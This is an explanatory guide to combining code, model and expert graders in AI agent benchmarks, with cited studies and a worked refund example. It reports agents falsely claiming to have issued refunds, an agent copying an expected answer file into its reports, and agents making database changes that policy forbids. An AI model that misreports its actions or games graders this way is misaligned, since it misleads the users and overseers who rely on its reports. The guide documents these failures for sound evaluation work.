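# How to combine, weight and audit code, model and expert graders in one AI agent benchmark

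## The three kinds of grader and why benchmarks combine them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment system, which it uses to carry out a task over many steps. A benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. Scoring is hard because an agent can, for example, settle a customer's complaint in many acceptable ways, and some unacceptable ways look fine on the surface.

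Benchmark builders can use three kinds of grader. A code grader is a program that checks the agent's work by fixed rules, such as by running unit tests or looking up a record in a database. A model grader, which researchers often call an LLM judge, is a language model that grades the work, usually against a written list of requirements. An expert grader is a person qualified in the task's field. Many benchmarks use more than one kind. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model grader for 90 of its 100 everyday tasks and code for the other ten, because most everyday requests end in a note or a reply that a string check grades poorly. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which covers healthcare administration, uses a model grader for 30.7% of its subtasks. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such benchmarks, reports that combinations are common and that expert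 judgment is still the reference for open-ended professional work.

### Tasks, trials and outcomes

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the vocabulary. A task is one test, with given inputs and conditions for success. A trial is one attempt by an agent at a task. The distinction matters because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. In ShellBench, each agent tried each task three times at each setting. Of the individual trials, 42.9% passed, but all three trials passed in only 26.5% of the groups of three.

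The transcript is the full record of a trial's messages, tool calls and tool results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. If an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", that sentence is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

What an agent tells a customer can contradict what the database records. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, though the database held no record of one. Among 1,730 failed trials on the simulated customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Advani counted 616 that ended with such a false claim. These made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the phone works.

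A rubric is the written list of requirements for a task, and a criterion is one separately graded requirement on it. The wording of the criteria can decide the score. One ShellBench task asks the agent to recommend a restaurant and name the files that support the choice. The agent picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 trials, but only 220 trials passed all nine criteria in the rubric, mainly because 518 failed only on naming the files.

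### What each grader reads, costs and gets wrong

A code grader checks the outcome and anything in the transcript that a program can match exactly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of τ²-bench, passes a trial only if the final database is identical to a goal state prepared in advance and the agent's messages contain certain required text, such as a price. Running this check costs almost nothing, but preparing the tasks is expensive. Yao and colleagues had to word every task so that the company's policy allowed exactly one end state, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities.

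Code graders can reject correct work that differs from the expected form. Anthropic mentions a grader that penalised the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 trials that scripted checkers had marked as failures. They concluded that the agent had done the task in 16 of them (10.7%) and that another seven had failed because the task itself was broken. The checkers had rejected valid work in five of 23 trials from WebArena, a set of web tasks, but in none of 24 from WorkArena, whose checkers inspect records in business software.

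Code graders also miss any failure they do not test for. In one τ-bench airline task, a customer wants a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. If it is, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues had warned that a pass might not be enough to show success, because an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of τ-bench passes, though a model grader made most of those judgments, so the range includes its errors. τ-bench has been revised since its release, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, still lists unsolvable tasks among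 τ-bench's faults.

A model grader can judge requirements that no fixed rule captures, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. It reads whatever its builders supply: the transcript, the final message, or the files themselves. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the grader has a workspace where it views the pages of a report and inspects the formulas in a spreadsheet. Model graders are also inexpensive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that ordinary language models cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts, where one verdict covers one criterion on one piece of work. At the upper price, grading 1,000 trials on five criteria each would cost about $20. Grading long agent transcripts would cost more, because those figures come from student answers, essays and chat replies, but it would still cost far less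 than a person's time.

Model graders are less consistent in their errors than code. The same model can return different verdicts on the same work, and it tends to give too much credit. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of model graders on computer-use trials, wrongly accepted trials outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and by about two to one for the strongest graders. The verdicts depended more on the agent's narrative than on the screenshots. Advani found the same weakness with refunds and bookings. Graders rated a trial as more complete when the agent used confident closing language, and even with the full task specification they did only moderately better than chance at separating false claims from real completions.

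Model graders are not always lenient, and the ones Advani used, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven mostly newer models each gave student projects lower marks on average than the teaching assistants had. Anyone who uses a model grader has to measure whether it marks too high or too low on the work in question.

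Experts can read everything and apply their knowledge of the field, but they are slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals ranked work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour.

Experts also disagree, and how much depends on what they are judging. The GDPval professionals, who weighed style and relevance as well as correctness, agreed with one another 71% of the time. In MKA, experts agreed on 99.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts because each criterion stated the value or property to look for. A precise rubric removes much of the disagreement but may leave out qualities that are hard to write down.

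### Counting a grader's errors

A false pass accepts work that should fail. A false fail rejects work that should pass. To count either, somebody has to supply the right answer, and for a model grader that normally means people. Koc and colleagues had annotators judge a sample of ShellBench criteria without seeing the model grader's verdicts. On 278 decisions the annotators gave a usable reference answer:

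| | Annotators: pass | Annotators: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 186 | 12 (false passes) |
| Model grader: fail | 16 (false fails) | 64 |

Sensitivity is the share of good work that a grader passes, here 186 of 202, or 92%. Specificity is the share of bad work that it fails, here 64 of 76, or 84%. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.76. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that passes everything and so has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

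The agreement rate alone does not reveal that last case. The model grader agreed with the annotators on 90% of these decisions, but a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 73%.

Koc and colleagues chose the decisions partly by the grader's own verdict, so the sample may not have the same balance of passes and fails as the whole benchmark. If it does not, sensitivity and specificity over the whole benchmark will differ from the percentages given here.

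### Scale against validity

A cheap grader can cover every trial, which reduces statistical error. When about half of the trials pass, the score's 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 trials and about three with 1,000.

More trials do nothing, however, about a grader that is wrong in a consistent way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a model grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Let θ be the true share of good work. The expected score is then

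0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ),

that is, the good work that passes plus the bad work that slips through. An agent that really succeeds half of the time gets 60%, whether the benchmark has a hundred trials or a million. This grader overstates every true success rate below 75% and understates every rate above it. Large numbers only make the wrong score look more precise.

A score can also mislead because the rubric has no category for an important problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. A model grader scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, and half of them, such as phantom items in the cart and mishandled order confirmations, fell outside all three categories. The grader's free-text notes often described such problems correctly, but 113 of the 114 notes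 about carts and confirmations accompanied a low score for brand voice, so anyone reading only the scores would have thought the agent had a problem with its tone.

Expert grades usually come closest to what a benchmark is meant to measure, but almost nobody can afford enough of them. Patwardhan and colleagues publish an automated grader for GDPval because expert grading is expensive, though they still recommend using experts. A common solution is to have code and models grade every trial and experts grade some of the same trials, so that the cheaper grades can be compared with the expert ones.

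### Two meanings of weight

People who combine grades often speak of weighting them, and the word covers two different things.

An importance weight is how much a requirement counts in the score. The experts who wrote MKA's rubrics gave each of its 14,284 criteria a weight from 1 to 5, and an agent's score is the weighted share of criteria it satisfies. These weights are value judgments. People can argue about whether a correct total deserves a 5 and a tidy layout a 2, but no experiment can settle it. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office work, makes the choice visible by reporting an unweighted score alongside scores that weight tasks by the human hours they took and by their price.

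A reliability weight is how much a grader's verdict counts as evidence, and it has to come from the grader's measured errors. On ShellBench's safety criteria, annotators confirmed 81 of the 84 passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 fails. On these figures, a safety pass from that grader is strong evidence, but a safety fail is right only slightly more than half the time, though 17 fails is a small sample.

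Confusing a criterion's importance with its grader's reliability does damage. Safety may well be the most important thing in the rubric. If a builder notices that the safety fails are unreliable and responds by lowering the weight on safety, then safety counts for less in the benchmark only because its grader is faulty. It is better to find a more reliable grader for those criteria, or to have a person confirm each fail.

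### A refund benchmark

Suppose a retailer wants to know how well a customer-support agent handles refunds. The retailer writes 1,000 refund tasks, each with a simulated customer, an order history and the same refund policy. In some tasks, the agent should refuse the refund. The agent attempts each task once, which gives 1,000 trials.

A code grader compares the database at the end of every trial with the expected state: the right order, the right amount, and no refund where the policy forbids one. A model grader reads the transcript and the policy for every trial and returns a single pass or fail for how the agent handled the whole case, including whether it verified the customer's identity, gave an accurate explanation and treated the customer decently.

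The retailer then draws 100 of the 1,000 trials at random as the expert-graded sample. Experienced support staff answer the same question about these trials as the model grader, without seeing its verdicts. At ten minutes a trial, this takes about 17 hours, while grading all 1,000 would take one person about four working weeks. The draw is random because the experts' grades would not represent the other 900 trials if the retailer picked the ones that looked suspicious.

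In one trial, the agent tells a customer that a $60 refund is on its way but never issues it. The database check fails the trial, but the model grader may pass it because the agent's closing message sounds confident. In another, the agent refunds the correct $60 to someone whose identity it never verified. The database check passes this trial, so only a grader that reads the conversation can fail it. The retailer needs the experts to find out how often the model grader fails trials like this one.

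## Deciding which grader checks which requirement

A benchmark builder can divide the work among graders in five steps:

1. Write down what acceptable work must achieve.
2. Split that description into criteria that a grader can answer separately.
3. Ask of each criterion whether a program can decide it from the outcome. If so, give it to a code grader.
4. Give the remaining criteria to a model grader, along with the evidence it needs.
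5. Keep for experts whatever nobody can put into a criterion.

The order follows Anthropic's advice to use code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly as a further check. The requirements come before the graders because a builder who starts with easy-to-write checks will end up testing only what is easy to check. Even careful builders are tempted to do this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted 233 tasks from 22 older benchmarks for *OmniStepBench* and discarded any task for which they could not define the required files or a reliable scorer. This makes the scores more trustworthy but leaves out some of the work that is hardest to grade.

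### Writing criteria that a grader can answer

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on it. The task description should also mention everything the graders check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, showed that a capable agent can fail when the description calls for a script without naming a file path but the tests check for it at only one path.

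Criteria need the same care. *LH-Bench* (2026) compared two rubrics for agents that turn visual designs into code. A language model wrote the first, which had eight headings and general levels running from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Experts wrote the second, which had four headings and boundaries that a grader can observe in the transcript. For example, a grader can check whether the agent created a certain file before it wrote any components, while "Did the agent demonstrate good planning?" is open to interpretation. Agreement between graders was 0.15 higher with the expert rubric on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The author, the number of headings and the wording all changed at once, so better wording may explain only part of the gain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that replacing model-written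 criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of model graders by about 27% in a test called RubricBench.

Some criteria cannot pass Anthropic's test as they stand. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria they had collected from existing benchmarks for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* These criteria depended on a subjective preference, combined several conditions, relied on missing information, or could not be settled from the evidence. For example, a criterion that requires the "most up-to-date" information has no fixed answer unless the rubric gives a date. Peng and colleagues could drop such criteria because they were studying graders, but a benchmark builder who drops them loses real requirements. The builder should instead split the compound criteria, add the missing date, and pass the subjective ones to experts.

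Wording can also help prevent two mistakes that Peng and colleagues found in strong model graders, which accepted partial fulfilment as full and added demands that the rubric did not contain. For example, "The agent named the policy rule that forbids the refund; it need not quote the rule" leaves much less room for these mistakes than "The agent explained the refusal".

### What code can decide

Code can check a requirement when the answer is in a known place, such as a database field or a spreadsheet cell, and the builder can write a rule that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. The rule should also check for unwanted changes. AutomationBench, one of the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues surveyed, uses only code to grade work in simulated business software, and it checks that prohibited changes did not occur.

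Code can check the agent's path as well as the outcome, for instance by testing whether it called certain tools in a certain order. Anthropic advises against this in most cases, because agents regularly find valid paths that the designers did not expect. The exception is when the job requires particular steps. For example, refunding a customer without verifying their identity breaks the policy even if the customer is genuine. ToolSandbox, another benchmark in the survey, lists milestones the agent must reach and "minefields" it must avoid, and triggering any minefield reduces the task score to zero.

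A builder can also grade how an agent worked without letting that grade affect the result. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), a fixed check of the final answer decides whether a trial passes, and model graders score the transcript only to help explain what happened. Passing trials averaged 72.2% on the transcript rubric, and failing trials averaged 45.8%. Adding the rubric points to the benchmark score would therefore have given substantial credit to trials that ended in a wrong answer.

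### Converting expert rubrics into code

*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI applies this division to agents that do office work on a computer. People write the rubric first, so that it captures what professionals consider correct. The company then writes code checks only for the items that a program can decide accurately, and tests each check on a deliberately defective file before using it. A model grades the remaining items, and a human expert verifies that the model's inputs are complete.

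The main gain from conversion is repeatability. When Shi and colleagues gave their model grader three identical copies of the same output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the program scored all three the same. They recommend code for anything that must come out the same every time, such as counts and format checks. The programs also passed 99.5% of the items that the model grader had passed, but this figure doesn't measure how often they passed items that the model grader had rejected.

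Conversion can lose part of what the expert meant, in several ways:

- **Other correct answers.** One task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop work, asks the agent to arrange a meeting. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that arranges it with a small difference in timing or format gets zero, the same as an agent that never tried.
- **Meaning and structure.** An expert may ask for a table that gives revenue by quarter. If the program only searches the file for the right numbers, an agent can pass by listing them without labels.
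- **How the agent got the answer.** A program that compares the work with an expected file also rewards copying. Shi and colleagues caught an agent that had opened the answer file and copied its text into two financial risk reports. They now recompute results from the agent's own submission and use the expected file only as a secondary check.
- **Anything the program does not test.** After Shi and colleagues corrupted the most important number in 38 documents, 25 of the 38 programs still gave full marks.

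The last figure comes from programs that coding models wrote in bulk, so a careful engineer would probably do better. It is still a good reason to compare each converted check with the expert's original sentence to see what is missing. Often the criterion should be split in two, so that code confirms that the revenue figure is right and a model grader confirms that the table labels it correctly.

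### What the model grader may open

A model grader can only judge what it receives. In one test by Shi and colleagues, the software that prepared a financial memo for the model grader extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The grader marked the chart items as correct anyway, though it noted that it could not verify them. The memo was known to be a perfect answer, but it scored only 0.5 overall. Once the grader received the charts, the score rose to 0.98, and the grader also caught an error in another model's chart, which showed a loss as a gain.

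*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with different kinds of access. Investment bankers first judged 2,464 criteria across 24 tasks. The paper also uses 396 judgments on personal tasks such as managing a calendar and sending messages. The table gives the share of criteria each grader got wrong.

| What the grader could use | Banking | Personal tasks |
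|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Original files and the agent's tools, without permission to change the work | 9.2% | 5.3% |

The grader in the last row is the researchers' own. The three graders differ in more than their access, so the table compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of access. Access to files is not enough by itself. A fourth grader, which opened files by following a fixed series of steps, was wrong on 18.5% of the banking criteria and 19.8% of the personal ones.

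The personal tasks show most clearly why a grader's evidence should match the criterion. Many of their criteria depended on whether the agent had sent a message or created an event, which a transcript records but text extracted from files may not. *BankerToolBench* (2026), the source of the banking tasks, points out that converting a spreadsheet to text replaces its formulas with their values, so a grader can no longer check the formulas. Its model grader can use the same tools as the agent and run code on the spreadsheet.

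Giving a grader more access helps little on some criteria. On visual presentation, the grader with the original files was wrong 16.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the one that read only the transcript. All three graders in the table were wrong on about 15% of the criteria that required tracing a value from one place to another. Code would be a better choice for checking these criteria when the two places are known in advance. Dücker and colleagues also found no measurable gain from letting their grader use the agent's specialised data tools, probably because the agent had already saved the relevant data in its files.

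### One criterion at a time, and the option to answer "unknown"

A builder can ask the model grader for one overall verdict, for verdicts on all criteria in a single call, or for each verdict in a separate call. Anthropic recommends a separate call for each aspect of the work, and some evidence supports this. On StartupBench, a benchmark of professional work, Xu and colleagues report that the model grader agreed with experts more often when it graded each rubric item in a separate session than when it gave one holistic grade.

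How much it helps to grade criteria in separate calls depends on the material. Peng and colleagues tested six models on coding transcripts averaging about 49,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and on research reports of about 7,000 tokens. With four or five criteria in a call, every model became less accurate on the coding transcripts, often by more than ten percentage points. On the reports, accuracy changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

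Dücker and colleagues got a different result with a grader that opens files itself. They measured F1, which here combines the share of unmet criteria that the grader found with the share of its objections that were right. F1 rose from 0.858 with 64 criteria per session to 0.880 with 16, then fell to 0.870 with four, which cost nearly three times as much as 16. These differences are too small to establish 16 as the best number in general. The result probably differs from that of Peng and colleagues because a grader that can reopen files does not have to judge every criterion from a single reading of a long transcript.

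Separate calls can also become very expensive. One grader that Dücker and colleagues tested sent the full transcript again for every criterion, and grading a single task with an expensive model cost $189. One criterion per call is a sensible default for short transcripts. When transcripts are long, it is worth trying a few different numbers of criteria per call on work that people have already graded.

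Anthropic also recommends letting the model grader answer "unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Anthropic gives no figures for how much this helps, but the memo with the missing charts shows why the option is needed. The grader identified that it could not check the charts and gave credit anyway. An "unknown" should never count as a pass. It usually means the evidence is incomplete or the criterion is unclear, and a person should find out which.

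### What to leave to experts

Some qualities are hard to list before seeing the work. *JudgmentBench* (2026) mentions nuance, creativity, strategic judgment and persuasive force in legal work. In its study, practising lawyers graded pieces of work against expert-written rubrics and also compared them side by side. The researchers had set the order of quality in advance, and the comparisons recovered it more reliably than the rubrics did, in less than half the time. This is evidence against splitting everything into criteria, because separate verdicts can miss what an expert sees in the whole.

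A comparison shows which of two pieces of work is better, but not whether either is good enough. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests agents on remote-work projects, addresses this by comparing the agent's work with a human professional's. Three people judge each project as a reasonable client would, and decide by majority whether the agent's version completes it at least as well as the professional's. They agreed 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes each on average, or about 34 minutes in total per project. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work.

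### How recent benchmarks divide the work

Few benchmarks use experts to score agents' work. In Xu and colleagues' table of 79 benchmarks, 40 use code alone, 15 combine code with a model grader, and only two, GDPval and Remote Labor Index, use expert assessment. Nearly all the rest use model graders alone. Benchmarks mostly use code when the result is a database, a web page or a program, while model graders are more common for legal research, presentations and other professional documents.

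In OmniStepBench, Liu and colleagues choose one of three scoring modes while building each task. Code scores tasks whose answers or files follow fixed rules. A model grader scores open-ended tasks, using the instructions, a summary of the transcript, the final files and a rubric. Tasks with both kinds of criteria get a hybrid score, with each grader's weight fixed in advance.

Liu and colleagues' model grader sometimes gave credit for empty outputs, trials where the agent did nothing of substance, or work with required files missing. They therefore wrote rules to flag suspicious scores and had a second model, from a different family, review the flagged scores. Across 9,218 trials, this removed 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support. Code can check whether a required file exists, so it makes sense to run that check before a model grades the file's quality.

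*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has a more even mix of graders. It tests agents on office and technical work in which other agents give them false or outdated information. Code decides 1,147 of its 3,284 scored checks (34.9%), and a model grader decides the other 2,137 (65.1%). The team derived the checks from a reference solution they had run, which guarantees that each task is solvable.

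One of their tasks shows this division. A manager presses the agent to grant access to a dataset, but an image of the permission records shows that two of the three approvals do not match the request. Code handles three of the eight checks, which cover whether the agent opened the image and whether the system recorded two approval actions for the right dataset. The model grader handles the other five, including whether the agent told the manager about the mismatch and refused the premature request. One of the model grader's checks covers both whether the agent passed on a passcode and whether it requested a certain kind of access. A program could look for the passcode, leaving the model grader to judge only the request.

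The rankings of ten models by code checks and by model-graded checks had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement is reassuring but does not validate the model grader, because the two sets of checks cover different requirements and a capable agent tends to do well on both. Scores can also differ widely when the rankings are close. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often ran out of steps, passed 44.0% of the code checks but only 19.5% of the model-graded ones. Lai and colleagues did not compare their model grader with human judgments, but as a precaution they used only the code checks for their main findings about how agents fail.

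### The criteria for the refund task

The retailer from the earlier example can now turn its requirements into a list.

| Criterion | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The database shows a refund for the right order and amount, or no refund where the policy forbids one | Code | Final database |
| No other record has changed, except as the task requires | Code | Final database |
| If the agent issued a refund, it had first confirmed the customer's identity as the policy requires | Model | Transcript and policy |
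| The agent did not claim any action that the tool results fail to confirm | Model | Transcript |
| The reason the agent gave for its decision agrees with the policy | Model | Transcript and policy |
| The agent was never rude or dismissive | Model | Transcript |
| Nothing else in the conversation would be unacceptable to an experienced colleague | Expert | All of the above, for the 100 sampled trials |

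Only the identity criterion concerns the order of the agent's steps, and it does so because the policy requires that order. It begins with "if" so that a correct refusal cannot fail for lack of an identity check. Peng and colleagues found that one strong model grader often enforced conditions that did not apply.

In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity by looking for a call to a verification tool. The retailer's agent has no such tool and asks for the customer's details in the chat, so a model grader has to read the conversation. If the retailer added a verification tool, code could check this instead. Anthropic's example also limits the conversation to ten turns. The retailer omits this limit because its policy doesn't set one and a confused customer may need more turns.

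In the earlier examples, the trial with the missing refund fails the first criterion, and the trial with the unverified customer should fail the third.

The model grader checks each of its four criteria in a separate call, 4,000 calls in all, and passes a trial only if it meets all four. Refund conversations are short, so sending each one four times costs little. If the grader returns "unknown", someone at the retailer supplies the missing evidence or clarifies the criterion, then runs the grader again.

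The experts apply the same four criteria to the 100 sampled trials and also return a single pass or fail. They record their answer to the last line of the table separately, because if it affected their verdict, they and the model grader would be answering different questions and comparing their verdicts would be misleading. When several experts object to the same thing, the retailer can write a new criterion for it and grade all the trials again.

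## How far grader types disagree on the same work

A benchmark that divides its requirements among graders will still score work incorrectly if a grader misjudges its share or an important requirement was never written down. Both problems show up when different types of grader score the same work. If their verdicts differ, one grader may have made a mistake, or they may be judging different things. The remedy depends on the cause, because even a perfect grader cannot supply a missing requirement.

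### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The best evidence comparing code graders with experts comes from software. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent receives a problem's description and the project's code, and submits a patch, or proposed code change. A code grader then runs tests on the patch. In a real project, the patch would also have to satisfy a maintainer, who decides which changes to merge.

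METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of the two standards in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, though they may have guessed some of them.

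Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

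After this normalisation, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while the maintainers would have merged its patches for about 23%, or 33% after normalisation.

The normalised gap is the better estimate of what the tests miss, because it allows for maintainers rejecting some acceptable human work too. METR's intervals understate its uncertainty, however, because they leave out the margin of error in the 68% acceptance rate, which is about 13 points either way with only 47 patches. The gap would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the merged patches, which would have raised the acceptance rate and exaggerated the normalised gap.

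METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, which would make the gap look too large if the tests often rejected good patches. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly because some tests in the original SWE-bench could reject correct fixes, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. To test its assumption, METR had maintainers review some failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, not a random sample, but correcting for a false-fail rate of 1 in 27 left the results much the same.

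The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, so their test passes were false. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For those patches, the test results were correct for what the tests covered, and the maintainers applied a further standard. Separating the two kinds of rejection shows progress that is barely visible in the merge rate. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality.

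The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so that reviewer's strictness may explain part of the difference.

The agents could not revise their patches in response to maintainer comments, as a human contributor normally would, and METR does not claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on their ability. Some rejected patches may have needed only a small correction, but that does not explain the whole gap, which remained similar when METR counted any patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

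The choice of grader also affects figures calculated from the scores, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes from the test results and about eight minutes from the maintainers' decisions. The evidence that merge rates also improve more slowly than test scores is weak, and the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

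METR's earlier study, the *Research Update* of August 2025, had a starker result but much less data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and considered none mergeable without changes, but only four of the 15 had passed the tests. Even if half of all patches that passed the tests were mergeable, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about one time in 16.

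All four also lacked adequate tests of their own, a requirement METR told the maintainers to ignore in the later study. Dropping that requirement would not have made any of the patches acceptable, because each of the 15 had at least three of the five kinds of fault METR looked for. The reviewers estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the original human work had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The March study is stronger evidence because it used actual maintainers, covered 95 problems and measured how often those maintainers rejected human work.

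### Newer models, and what reviewers miss

Both METR studies cover models that are now old. Newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition that grades partly on maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects, whose maintainers decided which faults would prevent a merge. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks, which shows that newer models still fail on maintainers' standards. The result does not replicate METR's study, because Cognition selected difficult tasks and reported no test-only score for the same patches.

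In one FrontierCode task, the agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line with the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails because the warning would be split if someone later changed where the function sends its output. A test of the program's current behaviour cannot detect this problem, but a maintainer who expects to keep changing the code has good reason to care about it.

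Expert review can miss failures too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports measurements of 30 merged fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Eighteen met the study's criterion for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they were no evidence that the fix worked. Reviewers can judge a patch's style by reading it, but its speed has to be measured, so expert approval is a poor reference for a criterion that a program could measure directly.

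### Forbidden database changes

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 trials of GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the airline and retail customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, which allow a comparison between a code grader and a model grader. The benchmark's own code grader compared the final database and the agent's actions with a prepared answer. The main model grader, also GPT-4.1 mini, read the messages and tool calls but was not given the answer or the company's policy. The following table is based on Im's counts.

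| | Code grader: pass | Code grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 1,136 | 929 |
| Model grader: fail | 17 | 78 |

The code grader and the model grader agreed on 56.2% of the trials. The 95% interval is fairly wide, from about 50% to 63%, because the trials are repeated attempts at only 90 tasks. A grader that passed every trial would have agreed with the code grader on 53.4%, only 2.8 percentage points less than the model grader did.

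Yet the model grader was very consistent. When Im ran it twice on the same trials, its verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. High agreement is easy for a lenient grader, because two unrelated sets of verdicts that each contained 96% passes would match on about 92% of the trials by chance. Rerunning a grader also reveals only random variation, not the mistakes it makes every time.

Agreement between two different models doesn't prove their scores are accurate either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both models scored too high on average, and comparing them with each other could not reveal this shared error.

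Im's 56.2% does not show which grader was wrong. To find out, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the trials without seeing any grader's verdict or the benchmark's answer. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy and made the right decision about changing the database. After weighting the sample to represent all the trials, Im estimated how often each grader was wrong about the first question:

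| Grader | False passes, share of all trials | False fails, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's code grader | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Model grader | 39.9% | 1.8% |

Most of the disagreement therefore came from the model grader's errors, almost all of which were lenient. But the code grader was also wrong on about 18% of the trials, so disagreeing with it is not always a mistake. Code graders can be much worse. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), correcting a faulty database check reduced a benchmark's overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%.

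In 11 of the labelled trials, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to leave the records unchanged. In one, a customer asked to cancel an ineligible reservation, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation ended politely, and the model grader passed the trial. The code grader failed it because the reservation should still have existed.

Im compared the model graders with a very simple rule: a trial passes if the database changes when the task calls for a change, or stays the same when it doesn't. The next table covers the 11 forbidden changes and the 55 trials that the annotators considered fully correct. All the model graders in it had the full transcript.

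| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's code grader | 0 | 9 |

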